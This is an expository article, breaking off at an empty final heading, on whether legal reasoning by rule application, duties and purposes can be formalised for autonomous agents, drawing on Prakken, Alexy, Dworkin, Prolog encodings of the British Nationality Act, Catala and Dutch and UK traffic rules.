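# Machine-executable legal reasoning: can duty-based, purpose-based and rule-applying reasoning be formalised for autonomous agents?

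## The three modes of legal reasoning and what it means to formalise them

Machine-executable legal reasoning is legal reasoning stated so exactly that a computer can carry out the steps and people can check them. AI and law researchers have pursued it for decades, mostly to build tools for people, such as programs that help officials process benefit and tax claims or that find relevant cases for a lawyer. Autonomous agents are machines or programs that choose their own actions in situations their designers did not specify individually. They raise a different problem, because whoever is liable for such a machine needs it to act within the law, whether or not the machine itself can bear legal responsibility. The self-driving car is the usual example. Henry Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, adds care robots, which may spill coffee over an iPad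 or fail to give medication on time, and trading programs, which have to conform to financial regulations.

Lawyers work out what the law requires in at least three ways. They apply rules to facts (subsumption), reason from duties and principles (deontological reasoning), and reason from the purposes a law serves (teleological reasoning). Researchers still disagree about how much of this a machine can do, and about whether an agent should reason about the law while it acts or conform to rules its designers fixed beforehand.

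### Rules, principles and purposes

A rule attaches a legal consequence to stated conditions, while a principle gives a general reason for or against a decision but does not settle the case by itself. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) started the modern debate about this difference in *The Model of Rules*. The University of Groningen's *Dworkin on rules and principles* illustrates his position with two examples. "A will is invalid unless signed by three witnesses" is a rule. It applies in an all-or-nothing way, so a will with only two signatures is invalid. "No man may profit from his own wrong" is a principle. Principles have weight, so a court can accept that one bears on a case and still decide the other way.

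The two kinds of norm conflicted in *Riggs v. Palmer*, an American inheritance case that Dworkin discussed. A grandson had killed his grandfather and then claimed his share of the estate. The inheritance rules entitled him to it, but the court refused his claim on the ground that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

A purpose is the state of affairs or value that a legal rule serves. Dutch traffic law, which Prakken studied in detail, has two purposes, safe traffic and efficient traffic. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act covers both by forbidding anyone to cause danger on the road or impede other traffic. These purposes can conflict. Google once capped the speed of its self-driving cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and Californian police stopped one of them for driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it.

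### The three modes

Subsumption means bringing the facts of a case under the conditions of a rule and drawing the rule's consequence. At a Dutch road junction, drivers must give way to traffic approaching from the right; a van is approaching from the right; so the driver must give way to the van. Many cases need more steps than this, because rules use general words and facts come in particular ones. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out the full pattern with a murder case:

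1. Whoever commits murder must go to prison for life.
2. Whoever kills treacherously commits murder.
3. Whoever knowingly exploits a victim's unsuspecting and defenceless condition in order to kill, kills treacherously.
4. Whoever kills a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions exploits that condition.
5. The accused killed such a person.
6. So the accused must go to prison for life.

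The rule Tx → ORx means that for any x that meets condition T, result R ought to follow. Lines 2 to 4 are definitions that connect T to S, a description in the words of the case. Given Sa (the accused, a, did S), ORa follows by ordinary logic.

Deontological reasoning starts from duties, prohibitions and principles whose force does not come from the consequences of the act. A pedestrian at a red light at night, with no traffic in sight, would harm nobody by crossing and achieve nothing by waiting, but still has a duty to wait. Prakken's *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* lists this among the cases where illegal behaviour may be socially acceptable. Calling the crossing illegal implies that the duty applies even when breaking it harms nobody.

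Teleological reasoning uses the purpose of a law to decide how to read or apply it. Tatiana Duarte, in *Legal Reasoning and Interpretation*, adapts an old example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A sign at a park entrance reads "No vehicles in the park", and somebody arrives on a scooter. The rider decides that the ban is meant to protect walkers from cars and motorcycles, and rides in. A police officer disagrees and issues a fine. A court could side with either of them, depending largely on which purpose it ascribes to the ban. Duarte mentions both safety and quiet as candidates, and a silent scooter might endanger walkers without disturbing the quiet.

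Lawyers usually present the outcome of such a case as a syllogism, with a legal norm as the major premise, the relevant facts as the minor premise and the legal effect as the conclusion. COHUBICOL's *Legal reasoning and interpretation*, a set of definitions from a research project on computational law, treats the syllogism as a way to test whether a norm applies, not as a method for finding the legal effect. Once the court has decided that a scooter is a vehicle for the purposes of the ban, the fine follows in one step. Had it decided otherwise, the ban would not have applied, and the deduction would have been equally valid. Alexy separates the internal justification of a judgment, which is the deduction, from the external justification, which is the argument for the premises. For Duarte, even the major premise is a product of interpretation and never just the text of the statute. Alexy still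 thinks the deduction is worth writing out, because it shows exactly which premises need defending. A program that performs only the deduction can therefore confirm that a decision follows from its premises, but somebody or something else has to supply those premises.

### Where the division blurs

The word "deontological" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. COHUBICOL reports that writers often define all legal reasoning as deontological because it concerns how things should be, not how they are. In that weak sense, the scooter rider's argument from purpose is deontological too. Moral philosophers mean something stronger. *Deontologism and Dialectic* (1983) describes the deontologist as someone who typically looks for rules that are binding regardless of the consequences of the acts they permit. A logic with an operator for "it is obligatory that" captures the weak sense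 but not the strong one, because the operator is the same whether the duty rests on a promise, a right or a forecast of accidents.

Principles are also ambiguous, since one can treat them as firm constraints or as reasons to weigh. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin distinguishes arguments of principle, which establish an individual's right, from arguments of policy, which establish a collective goal. Free speech is a right, while increased munitions manufacture is a goal that entitles no particular manufacturer to a contract. A right counts in favour of a decision even when the decision sets back some collective goal, so an official cannot dismiss the right just by pointing to a better overall result. Dworkin's principles are weighed against one another, but they act much more like firm constraints on the pursuit of collective goals.

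Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, gives weighing a larger role. He defines a principle as an optimisation requirement, which demands that something be realised as far as the legal and factual possibilities allow. A principle taken alone yields only a provisional duty, and balancing it against opposing principles decides how far to satisfy it. This leads him to count two basic operations in the application of law, subsumption and balancing, rather than the more familiar three. Purposes have no operation of their own in this scheme and would enter either as arguments for reading a premise one way or as considerations to balance. *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, a reply to Alexy, grants that balancing can be rational but objects that he too quickly conflates it with the interpretation of a fixed text. Balancing can be rational without being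 externally constrained, and that seems to me the right concern for anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, put the contrast in computational terms. They model norms as conditions to satisfy and values as objectives to optimise. In a situation s, the agent picks the action

a\*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) lying in the acceptable region,

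where v measures how well an action promotes some value and the acceptable region contains whatever the norms leave open. With no norms the agent is a pure optimiser. With no values any acceptable action will do, and if the region is empty the norms conflict. This looks like a clean split between duty and purpose, but Sileno and Zurek warn against taking it for one. A norm can require a particular outcome, and a value can attach to a procedure. Each side also translates into the other. An optimiser obeys, in effect, a duty always to choose the best action, and an agent content with "good enough" obeys a prohibition on anything below a threshold. In the other direction, a programmer can recast a set of norms as the task of minimising violations.

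Sileno and Zurek call the translation from values into duties lossy. A speed limit written as a hard condition rules out speeding, whereas a car that is only penalised for speeding may still do so if its other objectives score highly enough.

### What counts as formalising a mode

Formalising legal reasoning requires a way to represent norms, a procedure for drawing conclusions from them, and a way to connect both to facts. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the first two. It encodes laws for robots as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and > is a relation that ranks some rules above others. When a rule's conditions hold, its conclusion always follows if the rule is strict, but if the rule is defeasible, the conclusion follows unless a conflicting rule of higher rank also applies. Rules can mark their conclusions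 as obligatory or permitted.

Such a logic starts from facts already in symbolic form, but much legal reasoning happens before that point. In *Law and Logic*, Prakken and Sartor (2015) separate three tasks within a legal case. Establishing the facts often requires reasoning about probability and causes. Classifying them under legal concepts relies on analogy, precedent and the balancing of interests, particularly where a term has open texture, meaning that its application to some unforeseen cases is unsettled. Only the last task, deriving the consequences, is mainly deductive, with room for exceptions, and a system that performs it flawlessly can still get the law wrong because of an error in the earlier tasks.

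The University of Hamburg's *Legal Logic, Computational Law & AI (LLCA)* is a research project that addresses all three parts. Hamburg runs it with CIRSFID, a centre for law and computer science at the University of Bologna. The project grew out of a planning grant from the Volkswagen Foundation. The foundation's *Norm-based reasoning* lists funding of 147,800 euros for the year from July 2019, for methods that would let AI systems comply with ethical principles and values as well as precise legal rules. The researchers plan to use symbolic logic to represent rules and draw inferences, and neural networks to match rules to facts, according to the University of Hamburg's *Project Idea*.

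They also set three tests for any method:

- **Feasible:** the agent can execute it in real time.
- **Explicable:** the agent can explain its behaviour by reference to the rules, including why it is or is not following them.
- **Verifiable:** people can check the agent's behaviour before it acts and can cause harm.

Prakken would relax the demand for explanation. He thinks it matters most that the agent behaves lawfully, and that a log file of its internal actions may be enough if it ends up in a court case. He also doubts how much can be checked in advance once designers can no longer fully predict a system's inputs. The Hamburg plan faces a further difficulty because it uses neural networks, which are hard to explain and check, to decide when a rule applies.

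The project aims to avoid two failures. Blind rule following means ignoring the purposes, interests or values behind a rule, as a program would if it paid out the murderous grandson's inheritance. Misguided rule revision means taking purposes into account but misunderstanding them or the means of achieving them. An example would be a car whose software treats red lights only as a device for preventing collisions, and so drives through whenever its sensors detect no other vehicle. Protecting an agent against one failure tends to expose it to the other, because an agent that can depart from a rule can also do so wrongly.

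The project's list of methods is therefore long. It includes applying strict rules, resolving conflicts between them, handling unstated exceptions, narrowing a rule to fit its purpose, extending a rule by analogy, doing more than the law requires, and breaking a rule in an emergency. The agent would also need a method for choosing among these, which may well be the hardest item. Work published so far addresses parts of the list. The University of Hamburg's *Publications* include a formal model of analogy in civil law by Matthias Armgardt, who now helps to run a newer centre there for computational law and mathematical AI, which studies how to automate legal reasoning safely. The CompuLaw project at Bologna started from a similar conviction. CORDIS's *Computable Law*, the project's report to the European Commission, holds that law can govern computer systems only if it becomes a working part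 of them as well as an outside constraint.

### How an agent's task differs from a judge's

Most theories of legal reasoning focus on courts. Prakken and Sartor note that other people also reason with the law, but in different ways: a benefits clerk may simply apply rules, while a company plans its tax arrangements and a legislator compares costs and benefits. An autonomous agent differs from a judge more than any of these people do.

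An autonomous agent has to classify its own next act, often where no human can check or override the result, whereas a judge classifies what somebody else has already done. The agent doesn't have to reconstruct past events from evidence, but it still has to interpret its sensor data, and it has very little time. People who draft contracts also look ahead, but they deal with classes of actions further in the future, while the agent must judge a single act it is about to take.

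Most of the cases an autonomous agent faces will be legally routine. A self-driving car, for example, has to get from A to B within the traffic regulations, not determine who was responsible for an accident. Rule-based programs have done well on routine cases in public administration, but Prakken doubts that they will do as well in autonomous agents. Those programs depend on officials who first put the facts into legal terms and who can overrule the result, whereas an autonomous agent has no such official to rely on.

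Much of the best work in AI and law models the exchange of arguments between two parties. Prakken expects this work to be less useful for an autonomous agent that has no opponent.

Finally, unlike a judge, whose job is to apply the law, a car is there to take its passenger somewhere. Prakken therefore calls the behaviour of autonomous systems rule-guided rather than rule-governed. Such systems consider legal rules alongside social conventions, goals and common sense, and these other considerations sometimes outweigh the rules. His examples are driving slightly over the limit in a queue of cars that are all doing the same, and changing lanes where this is forbidden in order to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. He adds that even a rule-guided system needs a specification of what the law requires.

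## Applying a rule by logic: conditions, exceptions and priorities

In first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, the Dutch rule on giving way to traffic from the right becomes ∀x (Tx → ORx). Tx means that x is a driver at a junction with traffic approaching from the right, and ORx means that x must give way. From this rule and the fact Ta, that driver a is in this position, ORa follows. The O stands for "it is obligatory that", and here it can serve as just a label on the result.

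### From the statutory term to the case

The chain of definitions in the murder case from Alexy is an instance of a general scheme, which he calls the Subsumption Formula:

```
(1)     ∀x (Tx → ORx)
(2)     ∀x (M₁x → Tx)
(3)     ∀x (M₂x → M₁x)
  ...
(n+2)   ∀x (Sx → Mₙx)
(n+3)   Sa
(n+4)   ORa
```

Line 1 is the norm and line n+3 describes the case. Each M is an intermediate concept, closer to the facts than the one before. In the murder case n is 2, with treacherous killing as M₁ and exploiting the victim's defenceless condition as M₂. The inference runs from the bottom up, from Sa to M₂a, M₁a, Ta and finally ORa, and each step derives q from "if p then q" and p. If no line connected killing a sleeper with exploiting defencelessness, the deduction could not start.

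A valid deduction may not settle the case, because another norm may apply to the same facts and require a different result. Most of the logical work on subsumption since the 1980s deals with this problem.

### A statute as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, showed that a large part of a real statute can be written as rules a computer can run. They used Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and … Bₙ". Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981 deals with citizenship by birth. In simplified form, their rule for it is:

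- x acquires British citizenship on date d under section 1(1)
  - if x was born in the UK on d,
  - and d is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect,
  - and x has a parent who on d was a citizen or had settled in the UK.

Prolog works backwards from a question, so it follows Alexy's chain in reverse order. To establish a conclusion, it tries to establish each condition in turn, using other rules, stored facts, a calculation or a question to the user. In the sample run that Sergot and colleagues printed, the user wants to know whether someone called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where Peter was born, who his father is, and then several questions about the father, before it confirms that Peter was a citizen. It records every step, and the user can type "why" to see the rule behind a question and "how" to see the derivation of the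 answer.

The group's first version of the rule concluded only that x is a British citizen. But section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program also had to record when x acquired citizenship and under which subsection. A later section lets illegitimate children become legitimate when their parents marry, so the group had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that mentioned parents. An encoding of only the first few sections of an Act can therefore be wrong about those sections. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error for existing legislation.

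Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. The translation came to about 500 rules, and the group ran about 150 of them, covering the acquisition of citizenship, on a microcomputer. When a condition used a vague term, they assumed that it held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". An immigration officer can then decide whether Peter is of good character, but an autonomous agent has nobody to refer that question to.

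### Why exceptions defeat ordinary deduction

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion that already follows. In law, new facts can overturn a conclusion. If drivers must keep right on public roads and a car is on a public road, the car must keep right. That conclusion should no longer hold if a police officer is waving the car to the left, but classical logic cannot withdraw it. If a programmer adds a rule that the car need not keep right, the result is a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows in classical logic.

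Writing the exception into the rule solves only part of the problem. Suppose the rule now reads "keep right if you are on a public road and no officer directs you otherwise". In classical logic, the duty to keep right follows from this rule only once somebody has proved that no officer is directing the car, and every other exception must be ruled out in the same way. Drivers and courts instead apply the rule unless something points to an exception.

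Prolog imitates exceptions with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as established once every attempt to prove Q has failed. For instance, Section 11 of the Nationality Act sets out who became a citizen on the day the Act took effect, and subsection 2 excludes certain people. Sergot and colleagues defined "prevented by 11.2" separately and made "not prevented by 11.2" the last condition of the main rule. A person passes this condition if the program contains no facts against them, and a fact added later can reverse the result.

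The method depends on a closed-world assumption, that whatever the program cannot establish is false. This assumption can give the wrong result under section 1(2) of the Nationality Act, which treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a citizen or settled parent unless somebody shows the contrary. If the program treats its failure to find a qualifying parent as proof that there is none, it denies a foundling with unknown parents the citizenship that the section exists to grant. To apply the section correctly, a program must represent both the failure to prove something and the proof of its opposite. Sergot and colleagues could not derive all the negative facts from the Act, so they had the program prompt the user for them.

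Missing facts can also produce the opposite error. Robert Kowalski, one of the group, later developed Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer translates into Prolog. A paper he co-wrote about it, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (eds. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), uses the example of an Italian rule that a child born in Italy is a citizen if both parents are unknown, stateless or unable to pass on their own citizenship. The program checks that every parent on file meets this condition. If a user enters the birth but nothing about the parents, the program grants citizenship, because the condition is trivially true when there are no parents to check.

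For an autonomous agent, missing facts are mostly things its sensors have not detected. A car that fails to recognise a police officer will conclude, by negation as failure, that no officer is directing traffic. This default is reasonable enough, since drivers don't wait for proof that no officer is present. For "no pedestrian is on the crossing", the designer will want the car to require positive evidence that the crossing is clear. Logic can express either default, but someone has to choose one for each condition.

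Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* suggests, as a safeguard, allowing negation as failure only for terms whose list of rules the programmer has expressly declared complete. Legislators sometimes declare a list complete themselves. For example, section 37(4) of the Nationality Act says that no one can acquire Commonwealth citizenship except under the Act.

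### Which rule prevails

Another way to handle exceptions is to rank the conflicting rules without changing them. Default logic, one of the standard tools, has rules of the form a : b / c, meaning that if a holds and b is consistent with everything known so far, then c. Prioritised default logic ranks these rules, so that when two conflict, the higher-ranked one applies.

Lawyers already use three principles to rank conflicting rules. A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), so a statute overrides a regulation made under it. A more specific rule prevails over a more general one (*lex specialis*), and a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Alexy points out that applying one of these principles is itself a subsumption, which he calls meta-subsumption, with rules instead of persons as the facts of the case. If such a principle settles the conflict, the whole decision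 remains deductive; otherwise, the court may have to balance. The three principles can also conflict, as when an older specific rule conflicts with a newer general one, and then they must be ranked too.

Dutch traffic law explicitly states most of the priorities among its rules. Traffic signs prevail over traffic rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. Where speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. The detailed rules are in a regulation called the RVV, which ranks below the Road Traffic Act, so the Act's general ban on causing danger overrides them all. The RVV's drafters also deliberately separated general rules from exceptions, which makes the more specific rule easy to identify. Prakken considers representing conflicting rules and their priorities an essentially solved problem, and that seems right for this body of law.

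He reports one conflict that the statutory principles did not resolve. Article 54 requires drivers carrying out manoeuvres such as reversing, turning or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic, which conflicts with the ordinary right-of-way rules. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that Article 54 prevails. A program written in 2001 with every rule and ranking principle would have reached two incompatible conclusions and had no way to choose between them.

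### Keeping right on a Dutch motorway

Prakken works through a small example with three provisions of the RVV. In slightly simplified form they are:

- Article 3(1): on a public road, a driver has a duty to keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: in a traffic jam on a motorway, there is no such duty.
- Article 82(1): if an authorised official signals a driver to do X, the driver has a duty to do X.

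Article 13 outranks Article 3(1) because it is more specific. Article 82(1) outranks both, because Article 84 gives officials' instructions priority over traffic signs and rules. The outcomes are then easy to compute:

| Situation | Articles whose conditions hold | Prevailing article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 3(1) | 3(1) | The car must keep right |
| Motorway jam | 3(1) and 13 | 13 | The car may leave the rightmost lane |
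| Motorway jam, officer waves cars to the left | 3(1), 13 and 82(1) | 82(1) | The car must move left |

This version stays close to the legislation, but it is awkward for an engineer. Suppose a manufacturer wants its cars to choose the fastest-moving lane in a jam. Article 13 appears to allow that, yet whether it really does depends on every rule that outranks Article 13, and those may be anywhere in the law. Prakken's answer is to compile the ranking into explicit exception clauses:

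- Article 3(1), compiled: on a public road, and if there is no exception to 3(1), the driver must keep right.
- Article 13, compiled: in a motorway jam, and if there is no exception to 13, the driver need not keep right.
- E1: a motorway jam is an exception to 3(1).
- E2: an official's signal not to keep right is an exception to 3(1).
- E3: an official's signal not to keep right is an exception to 13.

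He then closes each list, a step logicians call predicate completion. There is an exception to 3(1) if *and only if* there is a motorway jam, an official signals the driver not to keep right, or another listed exception applies. The "only if" allows the program to conclude that no exception applies. This is the closed-world assumption again, now written out where a lawyer can inspect it. The engineer can now tie the fastest-lane policy to compiled Article 13 and its list of exceptions, which together contain everything that could make the policy unlawful.

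Compiling by hand can miss cases, however, as the example shows. An officer may also order cars *into* the rightmost lane during a jam, perhaps to clear a path for an ambulance. In the ranked version, Article 84 covers this without anyone having to anticipate it. In the compiled version, E3 does not cover it, so under compiled Article 13 the car still need not keep right, while Article 82(1) requires it to. Prakken means only to illustrate the method and marks further exceptions with an ellipsis, but a working program would need them written out. He recommends writing the ranked version first, as close to the legislation as possible, and having software compile it. Logicians have shown that such a translation is possible for prioritised default logic.

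Kowalski had used the same technique on the Nationality Act. Two subsections of section 40 allow the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship. Subsection (5) forbids this unless the minister is satisfied that letting the person remain a citizen would not serve the public good. If a programmer enters subsection (5) as an ordinary rule, "if the minister has deprived someone, the minister was satisfied", the program can infer from each deprivation that the minister must have been satisfied, but the rule does not limit the minister's power. Kowalski instead adds the condition "and the minister is satisfied" to both powers.

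Compiled rules are harder to read. Ken Satoh, who built a Prolog-based system for Japanese civil law, argues that lawyers understand rules more easily when the "unless" conditions are left unwritten. Kowalski and his co-authors agree and plan to support this in Logical English.

### Catala and the testing of encoded law

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around rules and their exceptions. Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* explains that legislation states the basic case first and then the exceptions, whereas ordinary programs start with the special cases, and that some of the law gets lost in moving from one to the other. A Catala file contains the text of the law, paragraph by paragraph, with the code for each paragraph directly below it.

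The main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on the sale of a home up to $250,000, or $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. The programmer writes the first figure as the general definition and marks the second with the keyword "exception". Internally each such definition becomes a term ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The computer evaluates the exceptions first:

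- If exactly one exception applies, the term takes its value.
- If two or more apply, the program stops with an error.
- If none applies and j is true, the term takes the value c.
- If none applies and j is false, the term has no value.

For a qualifying couple, the exception applies and the cap is $500,000. If the programmer forgets the keyword, both definitions apply to the couple, neither has priority, and the program halts.

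Catala thus uses compiled priorities from the start and never ranks rules while it runs. Stopping at a conflict is sensible in a tax office, where somebody can check the file. A car in moving traffic must act within the next second, so its designers would need to find every such conflict beforehand. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that could help. It generates test cases by running Catala programs while tracking the conditions on each path. One difficulty the paper mentions is that a general rule and its exception may be in different statutes, such as a tax code and a family code.

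Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps from Catala to executable code are correct. They also found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while encoding the rules in Catala. The proof does not cover the translation from statute to Catala, which a person still has to get right. For example, Section 121 requires the seller to have owned the home, and used it as a main residence, for two of the five years before the sale. The Catala version assumes that the two years of ownership and of use need not coincide, but Kowalski and his co-authors point out that the sentence can be read either way.

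An encoding can therefore look correct but rest on a mistaken reading of the law, and the usual tests will miss the mistake if the person who wrote the expected answers read the law in the same way. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) avoided this problem by testing an encoding of the rule that decides whether a Korean company is a small or medium enterprise against 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies reported their own status. The encoded rule agreed with 83 to 86% of the statements without a transitional provision, and with 89 to 90% when the provision was included. The provision, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, is in the addenda to an amending decree, where a person or language model encoding the rule from the main text could easily miss it. Companies can also misread the law,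 so their statements are an imperfect standard, but their errors are independent of the encoder's.

### The Highway Code's junction rules

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) make the most direct attempt to give these methods to a vehicle. They started with the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions (Rules 170 to 183) and wrote rules in Logical English so that human drivers and cars could share one text. Under the published code, a vehicle may enter a junction if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle. An ambulance may enter whatever the light, if it does not have to give way.

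They tested the rules in NetLogo, a program for simulating many interacting agents, on a map of three roads with two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. The simulation included cars, ambulances and pedestrians, and its human drivers reacted with delays and sometimes drove too fast. The vehicles could already drive and avoid obstacles without the legal rules. Adding the rules let a vehicle query the Prolog program to check whether its next move was allowed.

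Two further components dealt with violations. Monitors, acting as traffic cameras, flagged any vehicle moving past a red light. A validator then applied the junction rules to that vehicle, treating the violation as excused if the rules allowed the vehicle to enter and as punishable if they did not. In the published example, a car and an ambulance are both flagged for passing a red light, but only the car is liable to a penalty. This shows that the components work together and that one exception takes effect. Sartor and colleagues report no error rates, so the example does not show how often the system would judge a junction correctly.

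They also assume that the sensors are always right, and they leave rule priorities and open-textured terms for later work. The ambulance exception is also crude. Its condition is the type of vehicle, so an ambulance returning to the garage may pass the red light just like one carrying a patient.

A follow-up, Sartor and Wyner's *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, shows that parts of a rule can be lost when it is translated into code. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop at a stop sign with a solid white line and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The published code includes the duty to stop but not the duty to wait for a safe gap. Rule 170 recommends giving way to pedestrians crossing a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The code omits the turning condition, so it also covers a car going straight on.

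Sartor and Wyner made Rule 171 apply only when no exception covers the vehicle, and listed emergency vehicles as one exception. They concede that nobody can list every exception, so the program has a second, open-ended one for any vehicle with a "justification", such as rushing a patient to hospital. The validator is supposed to judge afterwards whether the reason was sufficient. But the published clause sets no standard for the justification, so being late for a meeting would remove the duty to stop just as a medical emergency would. Two other features limit rule-breaking. The car is meant to follow the rules when it detects a road user it might hit, and it has a budget of penalty points that shrinks as it breaks rules. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as a proof of concept and have not yet taken measurements from their simulations.

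### Exceptions nobody has written down

The logical method handles exceptions that someone has written down. Prakken similarly writes that such techniques cannot detect that a rule needs a new exception, or find the best way to resolve a conflict, unless a programmer has specifically provided for it.

A broad exception is easy to add to a rule, but the car must still work out when it applies. The Dutch ban on causing danger overrides the detailed traffic rules, so the closed list of exceptions to Article 3(1) should include the case where keeping right would be dangerous. No further rule defines what counts as dangerous, so the car must decide. The same problem arises with the Dutch principle that a person may break a criminal rule where this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by driving carefully through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital in time.

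Many exceptions appear in court decisions but not in statutes, as Georg Borges and his co-authors point out in another paper in the proceedings he co-edited. They criticise research on traffic rules for concentrating on the choice of logic and neglecting the prior question of which norms there are to formalise, and they propose a systematic search of case law and legal writing for unwritten norms. Their trial on a single German traffic sign added considerably to the norms in the written regulation. An exception from a precedent is no harder to encode than one from a statute, so this work extends what a program can cover.

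But a court must face the problem first. Before *Riggs v. Palmer*, even a perfect encoding of the inheritance rules would have let the murderous grandson inherit. Since then, a program has needed only one extra clause to exclude every later heir who does the same.

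## Deciding whether the facts fall under a legal term

A deduction starts from facts that somebody has already described in the rule's terms, such as "this car is on a public road" or "that child was born in the UK". Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to separate this step from the deduction. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder cases. No fact about roller skates settles whether they are "vehicles" under the ban, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences.

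Hart called the clear cases the core of a term's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, deduction can begin only after someone has decided whether the term applies, because "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". In his example, a rule forbids taking a stolen vehicle across state lines, and a thief has taken an aeroplane. A judge might list the features of a standard vehicle (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and check the aeroplane against them. The aeroplane fails because it doesn't normally run on land. But the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't require the judge to include that feature, and without it the aeroplane passes. A programmer who defines "vehicle" makes the same kind of choice, usually long before anyone has thought of cases like the aeroplane.

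Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a reply by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a truck in perfect working order set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for.

### Open texture, vagueness, ambiguity and missing facts

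"Driver" is a good example of open texture, because the word's meaning does not settle who is driving in a new kind of case, the self-driving car. For a century, people rarely had trouble saying who was driving a car. Prakken notes that the driver of a self-driving car could be the person behind the wheel, the car itself or perhaps the manufacturer. Prakken considers this particular question harmless for programmers, since the car has to keep right whoever counts as its driver.

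A vague term has borderline cases even in familiar situations. For example, Dutch drivers may not use full beam when following another vehicle "at a short distance", but measurement cannot determine where a short distance ends. A legislator could remove this vagueness by specifying a distance in metres, but could not remove open texture, because nobody can write a definition that anticipates every future case.

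*Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty about the facts. Let C(s) be the set of things to which a term s applies. The term is vague if, for some thing r, nobody can tell whether r belongs to C(s), even with perfect information. If the boundary is clear but the information is poor, the problem is uncertainty. For instance, a car may have an exact formula for its stopping distance on a wet road but only an unreliable rain sensor.

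An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "distance" can be spatial, temporal or social. Sentences can be ambiguous too. Van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging (2025), in *When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation*, adapt a provision of the Polish Criminal Code that punishes anyone who drives under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat. It has two readings:

- (alcohol or intoxicating substances) and a threat
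- alcohol, or (intoxicating substances and a threat)

A drunk driver who endangers nobody is guilty only on the second reading. The text alone does not settle the case, even though every word is clear and the driver's conduct is known.

An engineer needs to know which of these problems a rule has, because the remedies differ. Better sensors supply missing facts, a lawyer or court can choose between two readings, and a threshold can replace a vague boundary, but none of these remedies helps with a case that nobody foresaw.

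### Terms in Dutch traffic law

Prakken went through Dutch traffic legislation looking for terms that might cause a machine trouble. Most of it turned out to be fairly precise, since drivers can only coordinate their movements if the rules are clear. His findings fall roughly into three groups:

| What the term requires | Examples |
|---|---|
| A definition | Types of vehicle, types of road user, "road" |
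| Perception | Tunnels, crossings and roundabouts; a driver signalling left; a pedestrian who moves with difficulty; a vehicle blocking a junction |
| Judgement | Causing danger; impeding traffic; keeping right "as much as possible"; an emergency that permits use of the motorway shoulder; unnecessary noise |

"As much as possible" belongs with the judgement terms because Prakken takes it to mean that a car must keep as far right as is reasonable in the traffic around it, rather than as far right as is physically possible. That may be some way from the kerb.

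Applying some legal terms takes both perception and judgement. At a yellow light, a Dutch driver must stop unless the light is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Prakken lists this among the terms that are clear to humans but a car must learn to recognise. A car can measure its speed and the distance to the light, but "reasonably" leaves open how sharply it should brake when another car is close behind.

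Prakken wrote in 2017, when Google's car reportedly registered pedestrians as column-shaped blurs of pixels and could not have spotted a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Perception has improved greatly since, so the middle group is much less of an obstacle. But better perception alone does not enable a car to decide which noises are unnecessary.

A study of German law suggests that a few difficult terms can affect many rules. With the help of a law firm, Westhofen and colleagues formalised 111 rules relevant to motorway driving. The rules required more than 600 terms, of which fewer than 60 lacked a complete definition, about half because they were vague legal concepts. The researchers could completely formalise only 62% of the rules, because the rest relied on at least one of those terms.

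### The heir who killed his grandfather

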